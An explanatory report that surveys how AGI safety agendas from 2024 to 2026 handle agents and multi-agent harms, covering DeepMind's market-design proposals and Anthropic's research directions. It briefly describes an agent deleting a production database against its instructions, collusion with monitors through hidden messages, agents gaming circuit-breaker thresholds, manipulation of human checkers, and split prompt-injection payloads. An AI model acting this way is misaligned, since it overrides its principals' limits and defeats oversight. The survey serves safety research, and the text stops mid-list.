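# Agents and multi-agent deployment in AGI safety agendas, 2024 to 2026

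## What the agendas are and where they stood in mid-2024

An AGI safety agenda is a published document that sets out which risks from very capable AI an organisation will work on, and how. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Agendas are published by the companies that train the largest models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and by government institutes and independent research groups. Two early examples are *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Amodei and colleagues (2016) and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* by Dafoe and colleagues (2020). Researchers can use agendas to choose problems, and funders can use them to look for problems that nobody has taken up.

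Agendas are not binding, so an item can disappear from one year to the next without anyone having broken a commitment. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, legally requires safety evaluations of some general-purpose AI, and a developer that skips them is in breach. Companies' own safety policies fall between the two. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, note that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all published policies on how they will monitor dangers from their models and respond as the models grow more capable. An outsider can at least ask whether a company did what its policy promised.

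An agenda also differs from a research paper, which reports completed work. A topic can stay on an agenda for years without anyone running an experiment on it, and a team can publish regularly on a topic that isn't in its employer's agenda.

### From one model to many agents

A model is a trained neural network that takes in text or other data and outputs text or other data. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a control loop. An agent is a model running in a scaffold, so that it takes actions toward a goal rather than only answering.

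The scaffold gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model writes a request to use a tool, such as opening a file or running a program, and the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or text. The model is the same network as before, but much more can now go wrong. If a model drafts a mistaken payment order in a chat window, the user can delete it, but an agent with access to the bank account would already have sent the money. Delaney and colleagues point out that a model with internet access can do more than one without it, including more harm, and so needs different and probably stricter tests.

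A model is aligned if it pursues what its developer or user intends. This definition leaves out everyone else the model's actions affect. The omission matters little when one person talks to one chatbot, but it matters a good deal in a multi-agent system, which is any two or more agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them to interact. Examples include a team of copies of a model dividing up a programming job, and the pricing agents of rival shops, even if they have never exchanged a message.

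Agendas differ in what they try to make safe, and these differences fall into four levels of analysis. A company that uses AI to buy supplies can illustrate all four.

- At the level of the model, the concern is how the network responds to its inputs: whether it gives honest answers about a supplier, for instance, or helps a user to commit fraud.
- At the level of one deployed agent, the same network has an email account and a budget. A supplier's web page might contain hidden instructions that lead it to pay the wrong party.
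- At the level of one organisation's group of agents, one agent searches, another negotiates and another checks the invoices. An error can travel down the chain, or the checker can wave through whatever the negotiator sends.
- At the level of agents of several owners, the buying agent deals with the suppliers' selling agents. No single company controls all of them or sees all of their records.

We can compare the agendas of 2024 to 2026 by asking which of these levels each one works at, whether it covers harm from interaction between agents, which safeguards it proposes outside the model, and what experiments, money or commitments back it.

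The questions about interaction and about safeguards are easy to confuse. A system-level safeguard is a protection around a model, such as limits on what it can access or a monitor that reads its actions, and it may not address interaction between agents. For example, a monitor that checks one agent's actions for theft or sabotage will not flag any agent in a group whose actions are harmful only in combination.

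### How aligned agents can do harm together

Suppose ten agents each serve a different firm, and all ten firms rely on one shared service, such as a database that slows down for everyone under heavy load. Any agent can send a bulk request, which gives its own firm 5 but takes 1 from each of the ten firms, including its own. Each request therefore leaves the sender's firm with a net gain of 5 − 1 = +4, but the group as a whole ends at 5 − 10 = −5.

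Suppose *k* of the ten agents send a request. Each sender's firm ends at 5 − *k*, and every other firm ends at −*k*. Whatever the other nine agents do, a firm is 4 better off if its agent sends a request. If every agent pursues its firm's interest, all ten send requests and each firm ends at −5, a combined loss of 50. If no agent had sent a request, every firm would have ended at 0.

Each agent does what its owner intends, and a developer who tested one alone on the service would record a gain of 4. If one firm retrains its agent to hold back while the other nine still send, that firm loses 9 instead of 5. The remedies that work are changes to the service, such as a cap on bulk requests or a fee of more than 4 for each one. A company that owned all ten agents would bear the whole loss of 50 and could order them to stop, but nobody can give that order to ten separate firms.

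The example assumes that each firm cares only about its own balance and that the agents meet only once. Firms that expect to share a service for years may well prefer agents that hold back as long as the others do, and agents that can negotiate might reach such a bargain themselves. But safety would then depend on the bargain, which tests of a single agent do not cover. Broadening the definition of alignment to include the other firms' interests would not settle the matter either, because somebody would still have to decide how much an agent should give up for nine firms that are not its customers.

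Delaney and colleagues list failures of cooperation like this one among the risks of interaction; their own example is a collision between self-driving cars. They also list the opposite problem, collusion, where agents cooperate in ways that harm other people. Fairly simple algorithms that set fuel prices already show signs of it. Collusion could also defeat safety measures, because several proposals for controlling powerful models use one model to oversee another. Finally, interaction can cause damage that none of the systems involved aimed at. In the "flash crash" of 2010, hard-to-predict interactions between trading algorithms contributed to a fall that briefly erased roughly a trillion dollars of stock market value.

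### What the companies had published by July 2024

Delaney and colleagues measured how much of the leading companies' safety research went to each kind of problem. They read existing agendas and taxonomies, consulted experts, and drew up 11 categories of research into "safe AI development", which they define as developing systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accident. They then gathered relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, covering January 2022 to July 2024. They counted a paper as a company's if it appeared on the company's website or if its first author listed the company as an affiliation. They searched the websites by hand and used a program to search the preprint server arXiv for titles containing certain safety terms. They assigned each paper to the single category that fitted best, based mostly on its title and abstract, and used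 a language model as a check.

The first version omitted relevant papers because of a bug in the code. The corrected count, from 25 September 2024, is 80 papers.

| Category | Aim of the research | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on human preferences, even where people struggle to judge the output | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a network's inner workings into concepts people understand | 19 | 24% |
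| Robustness | Keep behaviour acceptable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce any tendency to gather power and resources | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | Make models report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Find ways of building AI that are safe from the start | 2 | 3% |
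| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Build small examples of bad behaviour in order to study them | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from interaction between AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the damage that a misaligned model could do | 0 | 0% |

Human feedback, interpretability and robustness account for 60 of the 80 papers, and all three are mainly about the model itself. Agents had no category. The closest was power-seeking, with 3 papers, where Delaney and colleagues discuss the trend toward systems that complete complex tasks without human oversight. The two categories with no papers were control research, which assumes that a model may be misaligned and puts checks around it, and multi-agent research, which studies how systems interact. Neither depends on making a single model behave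 better, which was the aim of most of the work the companies published.

Delaney and colleagues say that their count of zero for multi-agent safety overstates how neglected the area was. DeepMind had built Melting Pot, a suite of scenarios that test several agents for tendencies such as cooperation, and its staff had contributed to papers on norms and cooperation. The search missed this work because the first author worked elsewhere, DeepMind's website did not link to the paper, or a title such as "Melting Pot 2.0" contained none of the search terms. DeepMind also had a team for game theory and multi-agent research, although that team did not describe its work in terms of safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a non-profit that funds research in this area.

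Multi-agent work was a small area even on a broader count. Delaney and colleagues cite four missing papers from 2022 and 2023. Adding them would bring multi-agent work to about 5 per cent of the total, slightly ahead of power-seeking and honesty. That figure is generous, since the four papers deal more with cooperation in general than with large-scale risk. The count may also miss a little more relevant work because each paper is assigned to only one category. For example, research on debate, in which two AI instances argue before a human judge, is classed under human feedback, although it also raises a multi-agent problem because the method fails if the debaters collude.

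The study has two other limits. It covers only published papers, and companies have reasons to keep some safety work private, such as protecting a commercial advantage or avoiding helping attackers. It also excludes fixes to systems already in use and systemic safety, meaning work on the settings and institutions in which AI operates. The count could therefore miss much of what a company has done to protect its deployed products.

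To allow for unpublished work, Delaney and colleagues also asked what companies stand to gain from each kind of research. They found weak incentives for multi-agent safety. A developer's reputation suffers when the public can trace a failure to its system, but when a failure emerges from several systems at once, it may be unclear whom to blame, so no company has much to lose. Regulators face the same difficulty when writing rules. The research may also require competitors to test their systems together, which takes effort, exposes trade secrets and could raise antitrust concerns, though companies already cooperate lawfully on technical standards.

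Companies do, however, have a commercial reason to work on multi-agent safety. Delaney and colleagues expected the topic to "become more relevant" to companies because customers who deploy agents will want them to interact smoothly with other agents. But they thought some barriers might remain, especially uncertainty about who is to blame when something goes wrong. They therefore listed multi-agent safety, along with model organisms and safety by design, among the areas that may progress slowly without money or effort from governments, philanthropists, civil society or academics. Later counts of research can be used to check this forecast.

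What is useful to a customer can be bad for everyone else, which weakens the argument from usefulness. In the ten-firm case, the agent that sends the bulk request is the better product. A company that sells agents has good reason to study how they can work together on a customer's job, but much less reason to study how they affect the other nine firms.

The autonomy that made the question pressing has since grown quickly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of about 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 40 minutes for its o1, models from either side of mid-2024. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated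 AI capabilities (again)*, reports about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, of February 2026, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the same tasks, and that a horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. Estimates for messier work are far lower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a commentary of November 2026, estimates that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, compared with 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's chart at the same success rate. The horizons also don't measure how agents perform in groups. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's researchers as stating that none of their original tasks involved interaction with other autonomous agents.

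## Google DeepMind's proposals for safety in groups of agents

In December 2025, five researchers at Google DeepMind published *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal about harm that arises between agents, which they have since revised. They point out that most safety methods assume a single powerful system. Training a model on human feedback, or reading its reasoning for signs of trouble, makes sense if one developer builds the system and can test it before anyone else uses it. The researchers ask what to do if general intelligence arrives in another form.

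### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

According to the patchwork AGI hypothesis, general intelligence first appears in a network of specialised agents. Tomašev and colleagues define AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do. No single agent in the network would meet that definition, but the network would, because its agents would pass each task to whichever of them had the best skills or tools for it and break up any task that was too hard for one agent.

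The agents might form something like a company and pursue a common goal, as scientists at a research institute work together on problems too hard for any one of them. Or they might only trade with one another, as people do in financial markets, where prices combine information that no single trader has. Tomašev and colleagues worry most about networks that nobody planned, because a developer who deliberately built a patchwork AGI could include safeguards.

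They illustrate the division of labour with a financial analysis report that none of four agents could produce alone. Agent A splits up the request and sends agent B, which has a search tool, to collect market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, works out the trends from C's figures and B's market news. Agent A then combines the results into a summary.

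But the main thing each agent lacks here is a tool. If agent A had a search engine, a document reader and somewhere to run code, it might not need the other three. Google already offers something close to that. Its *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* describes how the Gemini agent could investigate a surprisingly high electricity bill. Gemini opens the utility's website, downloads past statements, extracts the data and runs scripts that trace the cost to a heat pump switching on at around 4 p.m., when power is expensive. The four-agent report shows that a group can have an ability its members lack, but it gives little reason to think that general intelligence will appear in groups first.

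The stronger argument is that a leading model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Tomašev and colleagues expect this demand to support many specialised agents, along with software that sends each job to the right one. AGI would then be a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents in which people mostly give directions and check results.

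Whether the cost argument works depends on the costs involved and how often the specialist succeeds. Suppose a job costs *G* with a general model and *s* with a specialist, plus *h* to find the specialist, brief it and check its work. The specialist succeeds with probability *p*, and if it fails, the job goes to the general model. The expected cost of trying the specialist first is *s* + *h* + (1 − *p*)*G*, which is less than *G* whenever *s* + *h* < *pG*. With *G* = 10, *s* = 1, *h* = 2 and *p* = 0.6, the expected cost is 7, compared with 10 for the general model alone. If the general model's price falls to 4, trying the specialist first has an expected cost of 4.6, which is more than using the general model alone.

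Tomašev and colleagues expect specialists to stay slightly cheaper even if the leading models become much less expensive. But a slight advantage isn't enough unless *h* is close to zero. In discussing timing, they acknowledge that such costs matter. If agents remain costly to deploy and connect, the network will stay sparse and any patchwork AGI will come later. Electricity and earlier information technology spread in a similar way, and the large gains came only after a period of expensive reorganisation. Common standards could shorten that period. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024, connects AI systems to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol lets agents communicate with one another. If standards like these remove most of the friction, the network could grow faster than anyone builds safeguards for it.

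Eric Drexler's 2019 Comprehensive AI Services model is a precedent for the idea of distributed intelligence. Drexler argued that superintelligent capabilities were more likely to come from many modular services, each limited to a task, than from one all-purpose agent. Tomašev and colleagues examine the safety implications of a similar model, but their agents have more freedom than Drexler's services. An agent that can delegate work and buy skills from other agents isn't limited by definition, as a document translation service is, so someone has to add the limits.

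The hypothesis also depends on the weaknesses of single models. Tomašev and colleagues call the present range of abilities patchy, because a model may reason at PhD level on a hard problem but make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. They add that most models can handle software tasks only up to about 3 hours long. That limit was soon out of date for the leading models, as Cotra's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was about 12 hours. The leading models matter here because the hypothesis would fail if even one model reached AGI before the network. Their progress on long software tasks makes unevenness a weaker reason to expect the network to reach AGI first, though it doesn't prove that the unevenness has gone.

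If a single model becomes general first, the hypothesis will be wrong about the order of events. Much of the safety proposal would still apply, because Tomašev and colleagues also intend it for general systems that interact with one another. Part of the cost argument would also hold. A firm with access to an AGI would still have reason to use cheaper agents for its routine invoices, and those agents would still affect other firms.

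### Recognising a patchwork AGI

A developer can test a single model against a threshold before releasing it, but a network has no release date and its members come and go, so there may be no clear moment when a patchwork AGI arrives. Tomašev and colleagues suggest checking both whether the network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone and whether it does so across enough fields to count as general. The group of four agents in the financial report example meets only the first condition.

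For day-to-day monitoring, Google DeepMind researchers propose tracking the hardest tasks that the most capable groups complete, and how often new collaborations produce a new kind of ability. They would also map which agents communicate with which. A stable cluster of agents that exchanges a lot of information may be turning into what they call an "intelligence core". The change could be gradual, as skills accumulate, or sudden, if someone introduces much better software for distributing tasks. Monitors should therefore watch how fast capabilities grow as well as whether they cross any fixed threshold.

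These measures would be hard to apply. Showing that no member could do a task alone requires testing each member separately, with its current tools. Testing every possible group in advance is infeasible, since 20 agents can form more than a million different groups of two or more. A monitor would have to watch the groups that form, and would detect a new ability only after a group had used it. The map of communications is also ambiguous, because a busy payment system could look much like an intelligence core. Tomašev and colleagues note that most methods for finding such clusters come from the study of human social networks, whereas agents can copy themselves, disappear and restart, or create sub-agents.

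People may also be part of the network. Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if agents set the goals, coordinate the work, and hire people only for narrow expert tasks or physical jobs. Monitoring only the software would miss part of such a system.

### Insulated and semi-permeable markets

Tomašev and colleagues want to control the environment where agents interact as well as the agents themselves. This idea comes from *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper with the same first author. The paper introduces the "virtual agent economy" or "sandbox economy", a layer of economic activity in which agents transact with one another. Such economies can be designed or arise unplanned, and they vary in how permeable their border with the human economy is.

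Marginal Revolution's *Summary of a new DeepMind paper* (2025) describes a tradeoff in separating an agent economy from the human one. Crashes in a fully open agent economy could spread to the human economy, while a fully closed one may be safer but less useful. The proposals it lists include "mission economies", in which many agents work toward one scientific or social goal, and auctions in which agents bid for data, computing power or tools. Bidders would start with equal budgets so that rich owners can't dominate, but an owner could easily get ten budgets by registering ten agents. This is one reason the proposals also need digital credentials and proof that a real person is behind an account.

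*Distributional AGI Safety* defines full insulation as separating the market from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Tomašev and colleagues think a semi-permeable market is more practical. Its operator defines and monitors every channel in or out and decides what may pass. For the company that uses AI to buy supplies, the buying agent would read prices through an approved data service, not from the open web. It could negotiate freely with selling agents inside the market, but a person would have to approve the order before any money left the company's account.

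Tomašev and colleagues call the main difficulty the leakage problem. An agent market is valuable because it affects the real world, but every channel through which it does so can also let dangerous capabilities out. Human approval is a weak barrier at high volume. If the buying agents placed 10,000 orders a day and each took a minute to check, the company would need about 21 people checking orders full-time, eight hours a day. They also warn that a highly capable system might manipulate the people who check its work, or deliberately overwhelm them.

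### The four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues don't expect any one measure to be enough, so they combine market design, baseline safety for each agent, monitoring and oversight, and regulation. This approach, called defence in depth in security engineering, works well only if the layers fail for different reasons. If each of four layers independently missed one harmful event in ten, only one in 10,000 would get past all four. If they all had the same weakness, as many as one in ten could. Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in agents that are copies of one model, since they are less likely to be misaligned with one another. But copies also share blind spots, and a monitor running on the same model would share them too, so the layers could fail together.

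#### Market design

Apart from insulation, the main tools of market design are prices, records and automatic limits. A Pigouvian tax charges people for the costs their actions impose on others. In the ten-firm case, a bulk request costs each of the other nine firms 1, so the tax would be 9. A request that used to gain the agent's firm 4 would now lose it 5.

Tomašev and colleagues apply the tax to a shared database that agents search for information. An agent that fills the database with duplicates makes other agents' searches slower and less accurate, so the market would charge more for an entry the more closely it resembled existing ones. An entry that was 95% redundant would cost a lot, while new, verifiable information would cost little. But duplicates are sometimes useful, and similarity is only a rough guide to value. Tomašev and colleagues accept that the market would need a way to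 estimate the value of information for each kind of problem. They also suggest a tiny tax on every interaction to stop agents from flooding one another with offers, though this would make useful messages more expensive too.

Competition can work against safety. Checks take time and computing power, so a careful agent is slower and more expensive than a careless one. If buyers can't tell them apart, the careless agents get the work. Tomašev and colleagues propose safety certificates that buyers would pay extra for. This could work where a careless agent's mistakes would hurt the buyer, but not in the ten-firm case, where they would mostly hurt other firms.

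To make agents accountable, the market would register an identifier for each one, including those created by other agents, and link it to the owner's legal identity. A tamper-resistant log would record transactions and decisions so that investigators could trace a harmful outcome to its source. Agents would also pay a deposit before taking on high-stakes work and lose it if an independent AI overseer found that they had acted maliciously or negligently. The deposit has to be large if detection is unreliable. For example, an agent that could keep a gain of 50 from cheating, with a one in ten chance of detection, would need more than 500 at stake to make cheating unprofitable.

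Automated contracts could release payment only when the work met the agreed conditions. Ordinary software can't evaluate complex work such as a legal brief, so an AI judge would have to decide whether it passed. The judge would be an obvious target for manipulation, and Tomašev and colleagues want independent bodies to supply and test the judges.

Circuit breakers would slow or stop activity when warning signs appeared, such as a surge in transactions or one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources. A mild response would raise costs or limit the rate of requests for a few very active agents, and the most severe would pause all non-essential activity until someone identified the problem. The thresholds have to be low enough to catch a cascade early but high enough that the market doesn't stop on every busy day. Agents might learn to stay just below the thresholds, so Tomašev and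 colleagues would keep them secret and change them over time, as financial auditors do with some of their checks.

Finally, the market would have internal barriers. An agent in the section for running code would have to go through a slow, monitored gateway to call an agent in the section for data access. If the agents' abilities or resources suddenly grew, the market could quarantine them or cap their computing power. These barriers have a drawback, since agent D in the financial example would have to go through a gateway to get its figures.

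Tomašev and colleagues see a possible advantage of groups of agents over a single AGI, because it may be easier to regulate transactions that everyone can inspect than to align the hidden workings of one powerful model. That is plausible for harms that leave a trace in the transactions. They propose searching the records for patterns such as circular trades and signs of price-fixing. But they also point out that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high just by watching the market, without communicating. Each sale would then look normal, and an inspector would have to show that the price was higher than it would have been under competition.

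#### Baseline safety of each agent

Agents would have to meet minimum standards to enter the market and to stay in it. They would need to resist hostile inputs and pass regular re-certification as tests improved. Each would run in its own sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can affect, and would have to pass local safety checks before dealing with the rest of the market. Overseers would need to be able to inspect an agent's decisions and stop it.

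Stopping an agent is harder in a group. If an overseer shut down agent A in the financial example, agents B, C and D might continue the tasks A had given them. The market would have to track every delegated task so that it could stop those tasks too, and restart them safely if the shutdown turned out to be a false alarm.

Agents must also be able to recognise malicious instructions from other agents. Tomašev and colleagues favour protections that work even when an attack succeeds. In the CaMeL system, for instance, a separate program enforces rules about where information may go, so a model that follows hidden instructions still can't send private data to a forbidden address. This works only if someone has written the right rules beforehand.

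The standards assume that tests on a single agent predict how it will behave among others. Tomašev and colleagues expect that current alignment methods, which developers designed for agents working with people, will need to change for agents that deal mainly with other agents. They also say that strict containment of an individual agent may not be fully achievable, and that methods for inspecting a model's inner workings cannot yet replace tests of its behaviour. Perfect scores on all these tests would not solve the ten firms' problem.

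#### Monitoring and oversight

Automated monitors would follow transactions, information flows and the use of computing power, looking for bottlenecks, concentrations of power and possible collusion. Trained and certified people from several independent bodies would have the authority to investigate and intervene. Tomašev and colleagues also want red teams (people or AI systems that attack a system to find its weaknesses) to test whole groups of agents as well as single ones. After a failure, investigators would use standard logs of prompts, tool calls and outputs to reconstruct what happened.

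Agents may act far too fast for people to follow, so other AI systems would have to do most of the monitoring. Weaker systems would then need to reliably supervise stronger ones, or groups of them. Tomašev and colleagues cite early research on this but say much more is needed as agents approach AGI. The monitors must also have access to the agents' traffic, and a company has no right to the records of a supplier's agents unless a contract or law grants it.

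#### Regulation

Legal rules would determine who pays when a group of agents causes harm. Tomašev and colleagues take company law as their model because it allows a firm to be held responsible as a single entity without first deciding which employee was to blame. The comparison is only partly helpful, because agents from forty owners have no registered name, assets or directors in common, as a company does, and a court would first have to decide which agents belonged to the group.

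Other rules would work through markets. Licensed private auditors and insurers could compete to certify agents. Insurers could also charge more for risky agents or refuse to cover them, and a refusal would keep an agent out if the market required insurance. Insurers can set sensible premiums for frequent small losses, such as mistaken orders, but they have much less evidence for pricing a catastrophe that has never happened.

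Tomašev and colleagues also want limits on how much computing power or influence any one group of agents can accumulate, and common international standards so that dangerous agents have no safe haven. All of this requires some central authority, and they warn that whoever controls it, whether powerful people or the patchwork AGI itself, could disable the safeguards or use them as weapons. They call for institutions that keep the people in charge accountable, but don't specify how these would work.

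### Who could run such a market, and has anyone tried it?

A company can insulate agents on its own servers, and a large platform can set conditions for any agent that uses it. But the new protocols let agents of different owners deal with one another directly, without a market operator. An insulated market adds fees, checks and delays that its participants could avoid on the open internet. Owners with something to hide would therefore have the most reason to avoid such a market.

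A group of companies could agree to deal only through a supervised market, but each would be tempted to leave when competitors offered faster or cheaper service. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for deploying agents across organisations, describes coordination gaps that neither individual organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close. Insulating an open market seems to be one of these problems. A government could require agents that handle payments or run infrastructure to use licensed markets, and enforce this through the banks and utilities they deal with. Its rules would have little force over agents and services abroad.

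The proposal has little experimental support. Tomašev and colleagues report no experiments and say that many of the measures still need development. They recommend building several trial markets, starting with narrow and controllable uses. A first trial could be as simple as the ten-firm case. Agents would use a shared service with and without a fee for bulk requests, to test whether the fee reduces the combined loss or the agents find another way to pass on the cost.

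Parts of the baseline layer are already in use. Google says that Gemini browses and runs code in isolated virtual machines by default, that classifiers scan outside content for hidden instructions, and that another agent reviews proposed actions and is meant to require confirmation before high-impact ones. These safeguards apply to one user's agent. Their use in a product shows that companies can build at least part of the baseline layer, but not whether market design would prevent harm between agents.

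### Three Layers of Agent Security

In June 2026, *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) announced *Three Layers of Agent Security*, a Google DeepMind paper that presents some of these ideas to policymakers. The layers are individual agents, multi-agent systems and the wider ecosystem, where the aim is to help cyber defenders and make society more resilient. On the same day, the company published its AI Control Roadmap, a plan for monitoring and restraining the agents it uses internally in case they are misaligned.

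An unsigned essay, *From I Ask You Answer to I Say You Do* (2026), describes the policy paper in more detail. For individual agents, Google DeepMind recommends adapting ordinary computer security through credentials an operator can revoke, secure development practices, and a second model that reviews the agent's reasoning. The essay illustrates the need with an accident at PocketOS in April 2026. A coding agent working in a test environment had a problem with its credentials. It found an unrelated access token in the company's files and used it to delete the live database and its backups in 9 seconds, although its instructions forbade destructive operations. A token with fewer permissions would have prevented the damage whether or not the agent followed its instructions.

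For multi-agent systems, as the essay describes it, Google DeepMind starts from the patchwork hypothesis and warns that safety mechanisms for single agents may fail entirely against the collective behaviour of a network. The essay claims that human organisations offer no precedent for this. That seems wrong, since Tomašev and colleagues themselves compare such networks to corporations. The more practical part of this layer concerns three dangers in the environment that agents share, which the company calls "systemic traps":

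- Many agents try to use the same resource at once and overload it, as the ten firms did with their shared service.
- A false signal spreads through agents that react to one another, much as trading algorithms did in the flash crash of 2010.
- An attacker divides malicious content into harmless-looking pieces and places them in different sources, and the agents reassemble it when they gather information.

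Only the last of these needs an attacker. A filter that checks each document separately would let all the pieces through, so somebody would have to check the combined text too. The essay recommends circuit breakers and better market rules for these traps, similar to what Tomašev and colleagues propose.

The middle layer also deals with responsibility in long chains of agents. Suppose the supply-buying company's searching agent misreads a part number. The negotiating agent then gets a good price for the wrong part, and the checking agent confirms that the invoice matches the order. These last two agents did their jobs correctly, and neither could have noticed the mistake. Google DeepMind calls this tendency to carry out an instruction without questioning it a "zone of indifference" and regards it as normal behaviour.

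In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero define the same term as the range of instructions that an agent executes without critical deliberation or moral scrutiny. They add that an agent may hesitate to challenge a more capable one, partly because its training has made it eager to please and to follow instructions. Such obedience is useful in an assistant that works for one person, but it can let a mistake pass unchallenged through a whole chain of agents.

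Google DeepMind proposes a delegation protocol, a set of rules for handing over tasks that would establish who is responsible before work begins. According to the essay, current software for coordinating agents does not record who assigned a task and why, or what result the receiving agent agreed to deliver. If the negotiating agent in the example had known which machine the part was for, it could have noticed the mismatch and referred it to a person. The essay recommends adding agreed success criteria to each handover now, along with a way to escalate errors. It leaves reputation systems to further research because most current multi-agent systems are short chains that people arrange by hand, with no long-lived agents to build up a reputation.

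This layer gives policymakers fewer firm instructions than the layer for individual agents. The essay points out that the wording changes from "should" and "must" to "could" and "may", and that the recommendations become research topics and trial environments. This seems to reflect the evidence fairly, but it gives legislators little to put into law. Google DeepMind still sees the matter as urgent. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees* quotes the company's warning of a "narrow window" for settling security protocols before multi-agent systems spread around the world.

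The layer for the wider ecosystem assumes that some failures will get through. Montti (2026), in *Google DeepMind Admits Large-Scale AI Agent Deployment Is Unsafe Today*, reports a similar view from a senior staff research scientist at the company, who said, about agents on the web, that any system at scale will naturally fail. The headline is stronger than this remark, which gives as much reason to prepare for recovery as to judge present agents unsafe.

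It is only partly clear which teams produced these documents. *Distributional AGI Safety* lists its five authors' affiliation only as Google DeepMind. Tomašev is the first author of that paper and of *Virtual Agent Economies*, and he also worked on the delegation paper, so the three papers form a continuous line of research on agent economies. Rohin Shah, who announced *Three Layers* with Four Flynn, leads the company's AGI safety and alignment team, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026). The announcement does not list authors for *Three Layers*, but the shared vocabulary suggests that the research on agent economies influenced it.

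Both proposals leave much of the work to people outside Google DeepMind. Tomašev and colleagues end by urging other safety researchers to work on market design, and Shah and Flynn present *Three Layers* as a framework for policymakers and a shared task for industry, governments and academics.

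## Anthropic's research directions and its practice with agents

Anthropic's researchers, like Google DeepMind's, have proposed work on harm from interaction between agents, but such harm plays a much smaller part in Anthropic's formal policy. Sam Bowman, who leads a technical safety research group at Anthropic, hardly mentions such harm in *The Checklist* (2024), which lists what the company or a similar developer must achieve for superhuman AI to go well. He describes the essay as his own opinion and says most people at Anthropic would disagree with at least a few major points.

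### Safeguards around the model

Bowman plans around transformative AI, meaning AI that could replace people in any job they can do remotely, including AI research. He divides the work into three periods. In the first, the best models fall short of transformative AI. In the second, they reach it but are not dramatically superhuman. In the third, they are superhuman at most things.

Most of his goals for the first two periods concern the model itself. The central one is scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work people struggle to judge. He particularly wants researchers to use it to train trustworthy agents for complex, open-ended tasks. He also wants interpretability research to supply evidence for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

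Other goals are meant as precautions in case training fails. A developer should build safeguards around its models that prevent serious harm even if the models are trying to cause it. It would monitor the models' outputs automatically, have people check samples, and test whether deliberately misaligned toy systems can get past the safeguards. Bowman thinks this work may matter as much as conventional alignment work in the first period, largely because its progress is easier to measure. Delaney and colleagues had found no papers of this kind from the leading companies, so Bowman was asking for a considerable change of emphasis.

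Bowman comes closest to the problem of interaction when he discusses monitoring. He expects developers to need safeguards that analyze many session transcripts together. These could help catch, for example, someone who splits a dangerous project into 40 requests that each look harmless. They would help less with the ten firms and their shared service, because each transcript would show an ordinary bulk request, and a monitor would also need data on how much the requests slowed the service.

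Bowman imagines that AI systems in the third period "may feel more like whole freestanding civilizations" than like today's chatbots. The safety of such a civilisation would presumably depend in large part on how its members interact. But he lists no goals for this period, because he hopes that developers will have solved the main safety problems by then and that other institutions will make the most important decisions. By 2026, Anthropic was already running tens of thousands of agents.

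### A research direction for groups of agents

Anthropic's Alignment Science team published *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* in 2025. To write it, the team asked its members to describe problems they thought important and sorted the answers into categories. The document includes a short entry on interaction.

| Category | What researchers would try to find out | Main level of analysis |
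|---|---|---|
| Evaluating capabilities | What AI systems can do, and how much this affects the world | Model, with some work on one agent |
| Evaluating alignment | Whether a model has goals of its own, or hides them | Model |
| Understanding model cognition | What reasoning leads a model to its outputs | Model |
| AI control | Whether safeguards can contain a model that tries to do harm | One deployed agent |
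| Scalable oversight | How people can supervise systems more capable than themselves | Model |
| Adversarial robustness | How to withstand attacks through hostile inputs | Model and one deployed agent |
| Miscellaneous | How to make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge; how to govern groups of agents | Model; groups of agents |

Some of the control research also covers interaction between models, in groups where at least one member is untrustworthy. A model might manipulate or collude with the model that monitors it, so Anthropic suggests paraphrasing the monitored model's output before the monitor reads it, which would make hidden messages harder to pass. Anthropic also wants monitoring that works when instances of a model can send one another messages.

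"Learned governance for multi-agent alignment", an entry of about 240 words under "Miscellaneous", is about groups whose members are all aligned. Anthropic expects transformative AI to arrive as many AI instances, possibly of different kinds, that interact to solve difficult problems. This is a weaker claim than the patchwork hypothesis, because each instance could be generally intelligent on its own. It is also easier to believe, because a company that had built one such model would have good reason to run many copies.

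Anthropic lists four ways in which instances that are each aligned with human values could still fail together:

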